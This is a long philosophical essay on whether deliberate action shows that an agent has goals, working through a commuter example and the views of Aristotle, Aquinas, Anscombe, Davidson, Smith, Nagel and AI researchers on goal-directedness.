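# Does Deliberate Action Show That an Agent Has Goals?

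## The claim that deliberate action shows goals

Philosophers of action, economists and researchers who study artificial agents share the old question of whether anything that acts deliberately has goals. A common answer is that it must, because an agent that picks one action over another for a reason wants something, even if it cannot say what it wants in the long run. Stated this briefly, the view is close to a truism, but what it implies is much less clear. People who accept it often move, without noticing, to stronger claims about lasting purposes or about what an onlooker can learn from behaviour.

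Suppose a woman sincerely says that she has no goals in life. One morning she hears on the radio that it will rain. She packs an umbrella and takes the earlier bus to return a library book. Nobody forces her to do this. She could leave the umbrella at home, wait for the later bus, or keep the book another week. Do her actions contradict her claim?

### The argument in steps

Someone who thinks that it does could reason as follows.

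1. A deliberate action is one that an agent selects, for a reason, over other actions it could have taken.
2. To select an action for a reason is to favour something (the action itself, or something the agent expects to come of it) and to act under the guidance of that favouring.
3. Whatever an agent favours in a way that guides what it does is a goal of that agent, whether or not the agent can state it.
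4. So any agent that acts deliberately has at least one goal.

This claim is a reconstruction from several literatures, but its central idea dates back at least to the thirteenth century. Thomas Aquinas argued in *Man's Ultimate End*, a chapter of his *Summa Theologiae*, that if an agent were not fixed on some effect, "it would not do this rather than that".

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. Premise 1 is mostly a definition. Premise 2 is the main substantive claim, and its defenders ask what a reason for acting could be if it favoured nothing. Premise 3 is partly a decision about how to use the word "goal", but its last clause matters because without it the woman could refute the argument just by failing to think of anything she wants.

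She packs the umbrella because of the forecast, when she could have left it. The forecast is a reason to pack it only if she prefers to keep herself or the book dry. Doing so is then one of her goals, at least until she gets home. She would probably agree readily if asked. When she said she had no goals in life, she most likely meant careers, families and projects, which the umbrella has no bearing on. So her behaviour and her statement are compatible, and they seem to conflict only because "goal" has two different meanings here.

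### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The conclusion in step 4 is the minimal claim that every agent that acts deliberately has at least one goal, perhaps a brief one. This is weaker than two other claims. The long-term claim is that every such agent has some lasting goal that its separate actions serve. The identification claim is that an observer can tell from the agent's actions which goals it has. The minimal claim is true of the woman with the library book, but the other two need not be.

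The four steps do not support the long-term claim, because nothing in them ties her wants together into one purpose. Her wish to stay dry ends when she takes off her coat, and her wish to return the book ends at the library desk. Tomorrow she will want other things. People suppose otherwise because they wrongly infer from "every action aims at something" that all actions aim at the same thing. That is like inferring that all letters go to the same house because every letter has an address.

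The classic text on this issue, Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* (about 350 BCE), opens with the claim that every action and pursuit is thought to aim at some good. Aristotle adds that we cannot choose everything for the sake of something else, since the process would go on to infinity and leave our desire "empty and vain". If we desire one end for itself and everything else for its sake, he says, that end is the chief good. The regress shows at most that each chain of reasons stops somewhere, not that all chains stop in the same place, and Aristotle writes a little later that there may be more than one such end. In *Intention* (1957), the source of much modern philosophy of action, G. E. M. Anscombe criticised the Aristotelian proof of a single final end but kept the more modest result that some chains of reasons must occur if there is intentional action at all.

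Aquinas defended the stronger position. He held that a person has one ultimate end and wills everything for its sake, including jokes and pastimes. The person need not have this end in mind, just as a traveller need not think of the destination at every step. On this view, the woman would have a lasting goal that she has never noticed. But for the claim to hold universally, the end has to be very general. Aquinas says that all people want their own complete good but disagree about what it consists in, some looking for it in riches and others in pleasure. Knowing that the woman wants her own complete good gives us almost no idea what she will do on Thursday. She might also have a lasting goal that organises her life in a particular direction, but the errand gives no evidence of one.

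The identification claim fails for a different reason. Suppose a neighbour sees her leave with an umbrella and a book and catch an early bus. She may want to keep her coat dry, avoid a fine, or see a friend who works at the library desk in the mornings. Perhaps she thinks that people should give back what they borrow. She would act the same way in each case, so the neighbour can be quite sure that she had a goal while having no good idea what it was. More observation would help him. If the library abolished its fines and she still hurried to return her books, he could rule out the fine as her reason. So in her case the failure is one of degree. Whether enough observation would always identify an agent's goal is a separate question.

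The long-term claim and the identification claim can also each be true without the other. A spy may have a single purpose for thirty years that no one around her can detect. A toddler reaching for a biscuit has a goal that lasts only ten seconds, but everyone in the room can identify it.

### What makes an action deliberate

The word "deliberate" suggests a period of weighing things up, and Aristotle's account of choice requires this. He defined choice as "deliberate desire of things in our own power", and held that children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose, and that the same is true of anyone acting on the spur of the moment. The argument above requires less. The woman may take only one second to decide about the umbrella, as long as she has alternatives and selects among them for a reason.

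A reflex lacks these features. Suppose the bus brakes hard and her hand shoots out to the rail. The movement helps keep her upright, but she did not choose it over letting herself fall. Aquinas made a similar distinction using the example of a man who strokes his beard while thinking about something else. He said that such movements belong to the man but are not "human acts" in the proper sense, because they do not come from the deliberation of reason. They have only an imagined end, not one that reason has set.

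Many actions fall between grabbing the rail and packing the umbrella. The philosophical discussion *Two kinds of purposive action* distinguishes actions done for reasons from intelligent but unreflective ones. In unreflective action, the agent cares about the outcome and acts sensibly to get it, but may not be aware of having reasons, and may not even be capable of caring whether what it does is reasonable. An agent that acts for reasons is aware of them as reasons, and this awareness helps cause the action. The woman who shifts her bag under the shelter to keep the book dry, while thinking about lunch, might be acting unreflectively.

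That movement is a borderline case of deliberate action, but the minimal claim does not depend on how we classify it. If the movement is deliberate, the argument applies to it. If it is not, the woman still had a goal, because she cared about the outcome. The argument requires deliberate action to be sufficient for having a goal, but not necessary.

### Thin and demanding senses of "goal"

Premise 3 uses "goal" in a broad sense, to mean an outcome or way of acting that an agent favours and that guides what it does. A goal can be a whim as well as an ambition, however briefly the agent favours it and however little the agent would work for it.

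An agent wants final goals for themselves and instrumental goals because they help it reach other goals. Catching the earlier bus is instrumental for the woman, since she would not do it if the library collected the book from her home. Returning the book may also be instrumental, if she does it to avoid a fine, or it may be final, if she thinks that borrowed things should go back. A goal can be both, as with Aristotle's examples of honour and pleasure, which people would choose even if nothing came of them but also choose for the sake of happiness. Aristotle thought that people deliberate only about means, as a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. The woman's case fits this reasonably well, because she has already decided to return the book when she considers which bus to take.

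Writers on artificial intelligence often use "goal" in a more demanding sense. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, proposed one such sense in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018). He compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One looks at the rules and searches through the possible continuations for the best move. The other has a giant table that lists a move for every position. The two play identically. But if the rules are reversed, so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, while the program with the table plays terribly. Only the searching program looks as though it was trying to win. Shah concludes that to say an agent has a goal is to say that one can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal.

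This standard excludes some things that count as thin goals. Shah's example is an agent that picks whichever action has a name beginning with the letter A. If the agent favours acting that way, then under premise 3 it has a goal. Shah does not want to count it as having one, although he admits that he does not know how to draw the line in theory. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also sets a demanding standard, on which a goal-directed system consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The standard can also allow for degrees. According to the forum post *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an agent acts more as though it wants things the more its success depends on long plans that it revises when it meets obstacles.

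The demanding sense is different from the long-term claim, because a goal can steer behaviour firmly without lasting long. If the earlier bus does not come, the woman may walk. If the branch is closed, she may look for a returns box, and if the forecast changes, she will probably leave the umbrella at home. Her wish to return the book therefore predicts her behaviour across many situations that never arise, which makes it a goal in Shah's sense even though it will be gone by noon. The four-step argument establishes only a thin goal, not one that lasts or firmly steers behaviour. Using that goal to predict how the agent will behave next year, or under conditions it has never met, requires additional evidence.

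### Preferences, utilities and policies

Economists approach the subject through choices. An agent has a preference when it favours one thing over another. A stated preference is one the agent reports when asked, and a revealed preference is one an observer infers from what the agent chose when it had other options. The woman's statement about her life is evidence of the first kind, and her choice of the umbrella is evidence of the second.

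A preference becomes a goal in the thin sense when it guides what the agent does. Someone who prefers sunshine to rain but has no way of acting on that preference does not yet have a goal. Aristotle noticed that people can wish for things outside their power, such as a particular athlete's victory, but cannot choose them.

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers more. Suppose the woman's utility function gives 0 to a dry walk without an umbrella, −1 to a walk with the umbrella in any weather, and −5 to getting wet. If the chance of rain is *p*, leaving the umbrella behind has an expected value of −5*p* and taking it has a value of −1, so taking it is better whenever *p* is above 0.2. On this description, the radio changed her estimate of *p* but not her preferences, which explains how news can change what a person does without giving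 her a new goal.

A policy specifies what an agent would do in every situation it could meet. A commuter's policy, for example, would include which bus she would take on every possible morning, after every possible forecast. Economists and AI researchers often describe an agent by a utility function and derive its policy from that. Inferring a utility function from a policy is harder because any policy maximises a utility function that awards 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, as Shah observed in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018).

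### Goals an agent does not know it has

On web forums about rationality and artificial intelligence, the dispute has extended to whether an agent must be aware of its goals. In one exchange, a participant granted for the sake of discussion that anything intelligent must have goals, but said it would not follow that it is aware of them or can represent them explicitly. He added that most people, most of the time, have goals they are not aware of having. Another contributor likewise said that a simple robot has a goal but doesn't know that it has one.

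His opponent in the first exchange replied that if having a goal means doing everything for one thing and being incapable of anything else, then it is the mark of a fanatic and contrary to intelligence. An intelligent being understands what a goal is in general, so it can take up many different ones. A person may do something merely because someone she trusts told her it was good, with no particular result in mind.

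Both positions could be right. The first is about awareness and supports the last clause of premise 3. The second is about unity and permanence and counts against the strictest form of the long-term claim, that a single fixed goal underlies everything an agent does. The woman on the bus fits both positions, because she has wants she would not have thought to list and she has no master plan. Even the trusting person fits the minimal claim, since she favours doing what her friend recommends, and a way of acting can be a goal in the thin sense.

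If goals do not require awareness, it is hard to say which things do not have them. Forum participants asked about an infant's sucking reflex and about thermostats. One of them answered that a thermostat does have the goal of keeping a room at a constant temperature, or at least that describing it this way makes it simpler to predict than describing its workings. That may be a fair use of the word "goal", but the four-step argument does not support it, because a thermostat does not select an action for a reason.

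The opponent of fixed goals suggested that people seek different things at different times, much as a rock does different things depending on whether it is falling, hitting the ground or bouncing. If the comparison held, changing circumstances would explain the woman's morning, and mentioning her goals would add nothing. But the woman, unlike a falling rock, had alternatives to compare. She knew she could take a later bus, and explaining why she took the earlier one requires some mention of what she preferred about it.

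## Why acting for a reason seems to require an aim

If the woman's neighbour asked why she was putting an umbrella in her bag, she would say that it is going to rain. If he asked why that mattered, she would say that she doesn't want the library book to get wet. Premise 2 generalises from answers like hers to the claim that anyone who acts for a reason favours something. Anscombe, Donald Davidson and Michael Smith each tried to explain why someone who acts for a reason should always have such an answer. They disagreed about whether the reason causes the action, and critics have especially challenged the use of the word "desire".

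### The question "Why?"

Anscombe proposed that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, where "Why?" is a request for a reason for acting. In one of her examples, a man explains that he knocked a cup off the table because he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. His answer gives the cause of the movement, but he had no reason for knocking the cup over, so the question does not apply in this sense. It also does not apply if the agent did not know she was doing the thing. But Anscombe thought it does apply when someone answers "for no particular reason".

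Most answers invite another "Why?". In Anscombe's main example, a man is working the pump that supplies a house with drinking water, after someone has poisoned the source. He is moving his arm up and down to work the pump, working the pump to fill the tank, and, in one version of the story, filling the tank to poison the people who live there. Anscombe held that the man performs one action with four descriptions, and that each description after the first gives his purpose in doing what the previous one describes. The woman's morning has the same structure. She puts the umbrella in the bag to have it with her at the bus stop, and she wants it there to keep the book dry.

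Anscombe moved from this order of means and ends to the claim that the agent wants something by relying on the principle that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". She distinguished wanting from wishing, hoping and feelings of longing, because a person can wish, hope or long for something and do nothing. In her sense, wanting a thing requires some movement towards it and knowledge, or at least an opinion, that it is there. A dog that smells meat behind a door and scratches at the door's edge meets both conditions, and so does the woman. On this account, anyone who understands what her packing is for already knows something she wants, without having to guess at a hidden state behind it.

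A sceptic may reply that this makes premise 2 trivial. If trying to get something is enough for wanting it, we learn nothing new about people when we hear that they want what they try to get. The objection is partly right, but the premise still rules out an agent that acts for a reason without trying to do or bring about anything. Anscombe showed how hard it is to describe such a case in detail. In giving a reason, the agent tends to name either an end or something about the action itself that it was after.

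### A pro-attitude and a belief

Anscombe's account is incomplete because people often have several reasons for doing something but act on only one, and a list of the reasons does not show which. Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001) addresses this problem.

Davidson begins by observing that to explain why someone did something, we have to say what appealed to him about the action, not just that it appealed to him. So whenever a person acts for a reason, he has a pro-attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that his action is of that kind. Davidson calls this pair the primary reason. The woman favours actions that keep the book dry, and she believes that packing the umbrella is one of them. Neither part alone would explain why she packs it. If she did not care about the book, the belief would not lead her to pack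 the umbrella, and if she thought the umbrella was broken, her concern for the book would lead her to look for a plastic bag instead. We usually mention only one of the two because the listener can infer the other.

"Pro-attitude" is a broad term. Davidson applies it to desires, urges, moral views, aesthetic principles, social conventions and goals, provided that they are the agent's attitudes towards actions of some kind. A pro-attitude may be a lifelong trait or a passing fancy that prompts a single action. It need not involve a judgement that the action is worth doing. Davidson imagines a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never believes, even as he gives in, that it would be worth it. J. David Velleman has questioned the view that agents do something intentionally only if they regard the outcome as good, complaining that it portrays every agent as "a square". The minimal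 claim does not need that view, because an agent can have a pro-attitude towards something while thinking it worthless.

The pro-attitude is also more general than the action it explains. Davidson points out that indefinitely many actions would satisfy a person who wants to turn on the light, not just one exact movement at one exact moment. Similarly, the woman could satisfy her wish to keep the book dry with a plastic bag or a taxi. A goal of this sort leaves room for choice, and which action she takes depends on her beliefs about the available means.

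Davidson's second thesis is that the primary reason causes the action. Suppose the woman wants to keep the book dry and believes that the umbrella will do it, but packs the umbrella only because she has promised to lend it to a colleague. Her wish to keep the book dry gives her a reason to pack the umbrella, but she doesn't act on that reason. To act on a reason is to act because of it, and Davidson could find no better account of this "because" than the ordinary causal one. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons could not be causes, and Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus.

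One argument for the older view was that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas a reason is tied by its meaning to the action it explains. Davidson replied that logical ties depend on how we describe events. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, yet something did cause the fire. Another argument was that causes require laws, and nobody knows any strict laws connecting reasons with actions. Davidson agreed but denied that this matters. A man who sees a rock hit a window knows that the rock broke it, even if he knows no law that predicts which blows will break which windows. Davidson held that some law must cover the event, but that it may use quite different concepts, perhaps those of physics or neurology.

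These replies show that reasons can be causes. Davidson's positive case that they are causes is more modest, as he acknowledged. He argued that we should accept a scheme like Aristotle's, which counts wanting among the causes of action, unless someone offers a satisfactory alternative, because no other scheme promises to explain the connection between reasons and actions. He also began by saying that an agent has a pro-attitude "whenever" he acts for a reason, but when he answered his critics he made the slightly weaker claim that we must assume one "at least in a vast number of typical cases".

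He also came to think that a pro-attitude and a belief could cause a movement without making it intentional. In a later essay in the same book, a climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of a man he is holding on a rope, and knows that he could be rid of them by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His pro-attitude and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose. The example is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define intentional action in terms of causes. It does not count against the minimal claim, which is that a pro-attitude is necessary for acting for a reason, not that a pro-attitude that causes a movement is sufficient.

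Davidson named Anscombe among the recent writers who had urged philosophers to give up the causal position. He still called *Intention* the most important work on action since Aristotle, as Rachael Wiseman notes in *G. E. M. Anscombe*. They disagreed about causation, but both thought that a person who acts for a reason has an aim, and premise 2 needs only that. "Guidance" can mean causation, as Davidson thought, or the order of means and ends that Anscombe found in the action itself.

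### Smith's argument from goals to desires

Davidson counted a sense of duty as a pro-attitude, but some philosophers would say it is a belief about what one ought to do. If so, perhaps a belief can move someone to act without any desire. The opposing view is called the Humean theory of motivation, after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that reason alone never moves us. Smith (1987) gave the best-known modern argument for it in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*.

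The argument concerns motivating reasons, the states that explain why someone acted. A motivating reason need not be a good reason. If the woman had misheard a forecast for another city, she would still have had a motivating reason to pack the umbrella. The full argument is as follows.

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
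3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to have a desire.
4. So to have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a desire.

Steps 2 and 3 use an idea that philosophers call direction of fit. Anscombe illustrated it with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record, and the detective should correct it. If the shopper's own list says "butter" and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, and crossing out the word would not fix it. A belief, like the detective's record, should fit the world, whereas a person with a desire tries to make the world fit it, as the shopper does with his list.

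Smith wanted to replace the metaphor with something more exact. Let *p* be any state of affairs, such as the book's being dry. A belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person perceives that *p* is false. A desire that *p* tends to survive that perception and disposes the person to bring *p* about. When the woman at the bus stop feels water on the cover, she stops believing that the book is dry, but she still wants it to be dry, so she wipes it with her sleeve. Smith offered this only as a rough account of how the two states tend to behave, and it has exceptions. Some people cling to beliefs against the evidence, and a fair-weather supporter may stop wanting his team to win once it falls behind.

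It also explains why he thought that a belief could not take the place of a desire. A single state that was both a belief that *p* and a desire that *p* would have to tend both to vanish and to persist in response to the same perception, which Smith called incoherent. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, accepts this but argues that nobody needs to defend such a state. A belief could tend to disappear when one thing turns out to be false and also dispose the believer to bring about something else. Her example is the belief that adultery is wrong. A person would give it up if he found decisive evidence against it, but while he holds it, it disposes him to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong. Likewise, the woman's belief that she ought to return the book might move her to return it, and she would drop the belief if she found that the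 library had given her the book to keep.

Smith replies that such states are implausible even if they are coherent, because ordinary experience shows that people can keep their moral outlook without being motivated by it. A depressed person may still believe that she ought to do something but feel no motivation to do it. Bromwich answers that Smith asserts this without establishing it. She cites clinical studies in which depression affects thinking as well as motivation, so a depressed person may not be making the same judgement as before. This evidence weakens Smith's example but does not refute it, because having irrational thoughts in general does not show that the person has lost this particular moral belief. Philip Pettit had already objected, in his reply *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), that Smith had neither identified the central issue between the two sides nor settled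 it in the Humeans' favour. In 2024 Smith was still convinced that Hume was right about motivation.

The dispute with Bromwich is about step 3. The minimal claim needs only step 1, and step 2 helps to explain what step 1 means. Suppose she is right that a belief about what one ought to do can move a person unaided. The woman who returns the book because she believes she ought to is still trying to bring about its return. If the book is still in her bag at lunchtime, the remedy is to change the world by taking it back. She has a goal whether we call the state that moves her a desire or a belief. The goal may also be a way of acting, since a person can make it true that she gives back what she borrows.

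### Desires that come with the action

Thomas Nagel had already challenged the same view in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), before Smith's paper. Nagel distinguished unmotivated desires, such as hunger, which come upon us, from motivated desires, which we reach by reasoning. He granted that a desire underlies every intentional act if motivated desires count. But he thought this showed very little, because when someone pursues a goal intentionally, we can appropriately say that he desires it, whatever moved him to pursue it.

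Nagel was writing about prudence and concern for other people. Philippa Foot, who endorsed his argument, used the case of a man who goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. He does want to avoid being hungry, but Foot said that this use of "desire" indicates "a motivational direction and nothing more". The thought of tomorrow's hunger moves him, and we ascribe the desire to him because that thought moved him. In Nagel's terms, the desire is a logically necessary condition of his acting on the thought, but it need not be a cause. By the same objection, saying of the woman that "she packed the umbrella because she wanted to keep the book dry" may add nothing to "she packed it because she saw that it would keep the book dry".

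John McDowell also adopted the argument, and Jonathan Dancy extended it to all desires in *Moral Reasons* (1993). He treated every desire we cite to explain an action as merely a consequence of the agent's being motivated.

Charles Pigden gives the fullest reply in *A Niggle at Nagel*. On his reconstruction, the argument starts from the claim that "I do X because I believe that X is likely to bring about Y" entails that I desire Y. Saying that I desire Y therefore adds nothing to the first statement, so we need not suppose that the desire was a separate cause. Pigden accepts the first step for the sake of argument and rejects the last. If John is a son, then by definition he has or had parents, but it does not follow that his parents played no causal part in producing him. The entailment holds because calling him a son already says something about where he came from. Similarly, if acting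 on a belief always entails having a desire, that may be because acting on a belief already involves being moved by a desire.

Pigden considers a more generous reading, on which Nagel wanted to show only that our concepts do not guarantee a causally active desire behind every action. He thinks this weaker thesis is probably true, but not for Nagel's reason. He analyses a desire for Y as the ground of a set of dispositions. Someone who wants Y will tend to do X if he believes X leads to Y, to do Z if he comes to believe Z does, and to remove obstacles, as a man who really wants to whistle will take the chewing gum out of his mouth. Someone could conceivably do X because he believes it leads to Y and have none of the other dispositions. Pigden says this would be psychologically weird and perhaps deeply irrational, but he can find no contradiction in it.

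Smith can also account for part of what Nagel noticed. Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, identifies him as the leading defender of the thesis that an instrumental desire is at least partly made up of the desire and the belief that explain it. The woman's wish to catch the early bus would then consist at least partly of her wish to return the book and her belief that the bus will get her to the library. A Humean who accepts this can agree that we ascribe some desires almost automatically, and add that a more basic desire explains them. This leaves open whether there must always be a more basic desire, which Nagel disputed.

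Nagel did not need to make desires so insubstantial to resist the idea that reason merely serves them. *Desire, Judgment, and Reason* (2007) examines a position he described but did not adopt, on which all motivation involves desire and reason can assess those desires. On this view, the woman's wish to return the book would be a real desire, and she might have it because she had thought about the next reader on the waiting list.

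Nagel concedes much to the minimal claim in this passage. He writes of a person's "intentional pursuit of a goal" and asks only whether we need a separate desire to explain that pursuit. If he is right, we should be careful about saying that the woman's desire produced her action, but she would still have been guided by the prospect of a dry book, through her belief that the umbrella would keep it dry.

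### Pro-attitudes and desires proper

G. F. Schueler, in *Desire* (1995), argued that the Humean case equivocates between two senses of "desire". In the broad sense, a desire is any pro-attitude, so whatever moves a person to act intentionally counts as one. The narrow sense covers only desires proper, such as cravings, urges and yens, which a person can have and decide not to act on. Suppose the woman dreads going to the library because the librarian will be rude about the late return. She would much rather stay at home, and goes only because she thinks that borrowed things should go back. She has a pro-attitude towards returning the book, but she has no desire to go in the narrow sense, which contrasts with duty.

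The blog post *Moral Motivation* describes the resulting dilemma. If "desire" covers everything that can motivate, the claim that all intentional action comes from desire is trivial. If "desire" has its ordinary sense, the claim is false, since people sometimes refrain from doing what they want because it would be unwise or unjust. Intentions raise a similar problem. The notes on Smith's argument from MIT OpenCourseWare observe that we control our intentions in a way we do not control our desires, that the two feel different, and that intentions plausibly still motivate us. Once the woman intends to return the book, she may do so without wanting to.

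A Humean can answer that the broad sense of "desire" is not as empty as it looks. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* remarks that philosophers often use "desire" as a technical term for any motivational state. Smith's technical use has some content because it attributes a disposition to the agent. To say in his sense that the woman desires to return the book is to predict that she will not give up if the branch is closed. That prediction might fail, so the statement is not trivial, and it does not imply that she has a craving. The answer works best when there is more behaviour to predict. If the only evidence for the disposition is the one action it is supposed to explain, Nagel's worry still applies.

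Someone who defends the minimal claim can accept the broad sense, since premise 3 uses "goal" just as broadly and so covers the dutiful borrower as well as the eager one. But the defender must then keep to that sense. Showing that every agent has pro-attitudes does not show that every agent has appetites or cares about getting its way.

### What an agent aims at and what it only foresees

All these accounts tie an agent's goals to what it is trying to do, which excludes much of what it knowingly brings about. The woman takes her umbrella knowing that it will get wet and drip on the floor of the bus. Nobody would say that wetting the floor is one of her goals, although it is an effect of something she does deliberately.

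In a simpler case from Davidson, a man flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Turning on the light and alerting the prowler are the same action, but the man's reason explains it only as turning on the light. That would be true even if he had known the prowler was outside and not cared, because his reason would still have been that he wanted some light.

Anscombe discussed a version of the pumping story that makes the same point. The man discovers that the water is poisoned but carries on, because pumping is his usual job and he wants his pay. He fills the tank intentionally, but in Anscombe's view he does not intentionally poison the household, though he knows he is poisoning them and may well be to blame. The poisoning would be intentional if the poisoner had hired him for the day to get the poison into the house, because he would then earn his pay by poisoning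 the people, and their deaths would be his means. This would be true even if he told himself that he was thinking only of the money.

Anscombe had a public reason to care about the distinction. As Wiseman describes, she wrote *Intention* during the years she was opposing Oxford University's decision to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She argued that he had chosen to kill innocent people as a means to ending the war, so their deaths were not a side effect.

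Smith's account of desire suggests that we can tell the two kinds of effect apart by asking what the agent would be disposed to do if the expected effect did not happen. The woman will move the book if she sees it getting wet, but if she gets off the bus and sees that the floor has stayed dry, she will not go back and shake the umbrella over it. An instrumental goal also passes this test, at least until the agent finds another way to achieve the same end.

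We can still learn something about her preferences from an effect that she merely foresees. She would rather have a dry book and a wet floor than a wet book and a dry floor. If the drips were going to ruin a painting another passenger had put down by the seat, she might fold the umbrella into her own coat, and avoiding the damage would then be one of her goals. A utility function can represent all of this, but we can't tell from the number it gives to an outcome which features she was trying to bring about and which she was willing to put up with. For that we need to know how she would answer "Why?", or what she would do if things turned out otherwise.

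So the arguments from Anscombe through Smith show only that someone who acts for a reason has a goal in the thin sense. Having a goal in the demanding sense requires something like the wider set of dispositions that Pigden describes. Most people who want to keep a book dry have those dispositions, but acting once for a reason does not entail having them.

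## Deliberate acts that seem to have no aim

According to premise 2, someone who selects an action for a reason favours something. A counterexample would be an action that an agent selects for a reason while favouring nothing. Possible counterexamples include fidgeting, doodling, taking one of several identical tins from a shelf, kicking a door, keeping a promise that everyone else has forgotten, and dancing. Whether these acts have goals depends partly on whether they are deliberate, and partly on whether a goal has to be a future outcome or can also be a way of acting.

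### Movements the agent does not notice

While the woman with the library book looks out of the bus window, her tongue runs along the back of her teeth. She isn't trying to achieve anything by this. If someone asked her a minute later why she had done it, she would probably be surprised to hear that she had.

The philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy called such movements sub-intentional acts. According to the London Review of Books' *The Will and the Body*, he counted them as actions because they result from a desire to do them, but not as intentional, because the agent is unaware of them at the time. Davidson's concept of action is narrower. He excludes everything with a purely external cause, as well as reflexes and other movements whose internal causes are not desires, and treats the rest as intentional. A tongue movement that came from a desire would therefore be intentional, which O'Shaughnessy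 denied.

On either view the movement is not deliberate, because the woman did not select it over keeping her tongue still, so it doesn't count against premise 2. The critic needs an example of people who act deliberately without wanting anything. O'Shaughnessy thought that the woman's movement came from a desire, and if he was right, sub-intentional acts show instead that people can want something without acting deliberately.

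Many movements are harder to classify. *From My Arm Rising to Me Raising It* (Rigato, 2019) sorts human behaviour by how it feels to the person, from automatic and even unconscious movements to elaborate rational decisions. A single movement can shift along that range while it is happening. Suppose the woman notices what her tongue is doing, finds a rough edge on a tooth and keeps going back to it. She is now doing it deliberately, and she can say that she wants to find out whether the tooth is chipped. The critic has a better case if the woman notices the movement and continues without any such interest.

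### "For no particular reason"

Suppose she is drumming her fingers on the book's cover. She knows she is doing it and could stop. When the passenger beside her asks why, she says, "No reason."

Anscombe allowed "no reason" as an answer to her question "Why?", and she included doodling and acting on impulse among the acts that can get this answer. She thought that someone who says "no reason" accepts the question, just as someone who says "none" accepts the question of how much money is in his pocket. So a person can act intentionally without having a reason. Singh writes in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* that, for Anscombe, acting intentionally is necessary but not sufficient for acting for a reason.

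In *Actions and questions*, O'Brien disputes the comparison with the pocket. "How much?" is a request for a quantity, and zero is a quantity. "Why are you drumming your fingers?" is a request for something the agent saw in favor of drumming, and "no reason" doesn't name any such thing. Someone who gives that answer is correcting the questioner, much as they would be if they were asked why they stole the tarts and replied, "I didn't steal the tarts." O'Brien concludes that some intentional actions fall entirely outside the practice of asking for reasons, such as drumming one's fingers very idly, without seeing much appeal in it.

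O'Brien and Anscombe disagree about the question, but both accept that people do some things intentionally and for no reason. The drumming is not a counterexample to the four-step argument, because premise 1 restricts deliberate action to what an agent selects for a reason. It would be a good candidate for a deliberate act without a goal if "deliberate" meant only "intentional". In *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* (2008), Maria Alvarez treats the similar dispute about whether doodling is intentional as largely a matter of definition. People usually doodle intentionally if the word means "knowingly and voluntarily", but not if it means "for a reason", in which case we can call the doodling voluntary instead. A defender of the minimal claim may choose the narrower definition of "deliberate", but should then admit that the claim does not cover everything people knowingly do.

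The defender might try to account for the drumming too by saying that the woman simply wanted to drum. But Alvarez shows that "because I wanted to" can mean several things. A man who says it about selling his car may mean that it is none of our business, that nobody forced him, or that he had no ulterior motive. In all these cases he may well have had a reason. But he may also mean that he just felt like it. Alvarez argues that his wanting to sell the car then explains the sale but is not a reason for which he sold it.

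People can also have a definite aim but be unsure of their reasons. In an example from *Two kinds of purposive action*, Ayesha surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She is sure of her purpose, but does not know at first why a kiss should console him. If he asked her to explain herself, she might well say she had no idea.

The drumming is different, because the woman has no such purpose to discover. If the other passenger put a newspaper over the book and she moved her hand to the armrest to carry on, we would have some evidence that she favoured drumming. If she just stopped and felt no loss, our only ground for saying that she favoured it would be that she had been doing it. Idle acts like this probably show that a person can do something knowingly and voluntarily without a goal, but they do not show that she can act for a reason without one.

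The minimal claim is also about agents, not about each thing they do, so an agent with one goal satisfies it even if many of her acts are idle. To refute it with idle acts, a critic would have to describe an agent whose deliberate acts were all idle. Anscombe argued that even intentional acts could not all be idle, because if "for no particular reason" were the only answer anyone ever gave to the question "Why?", there would be no such question and no intentional action. She added that the answer does not always make sense. If the woman had spent the morning burying her saucepans in the garden and told her neighbour that she had no particular reason, he would know what the words meant but would not understand her.

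### Picking between identical things

On the way home the woman stops to buy soup. The shelf holds a dozen identical tins, and she takes the third from the left. She does this deliberately, but she cannot say why she takes that tin rather than the one beside it, because nothing about the third tin appeals to her more. This seems to conflict with premise 1, that a deliberate agent selects an action, for a reason, over others she could have taken.

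Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser discussed such cases in "Picking and Choosing" (1977). People choose when they decide on the basis of reasons, and they pick when they are strictly indifferent between the alternatives. One of Ullmann-Margalit's examples is a row of soup tins. She thought picking was very common, especially in commercial societies, where life would be much harder if people tried to choose every time. In another of her examples, someone offers you a bowl of what you take to be identical sweets and lets you have only one. You don't prefer any sweet to another, but you would rather take one than none.

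That last preference provides the goal. You reach into the bowl because you want a sweet, though you have no reason to take one sweet over another. Likewise, the woman has a reason to take a tin of soup rather than go home without one, and any of the twelve would do. Premise 1 should therefore require a reason for preferring what the agent does to at least one alternative, not to every alternative. Picking is then compatible with the minimal claim.

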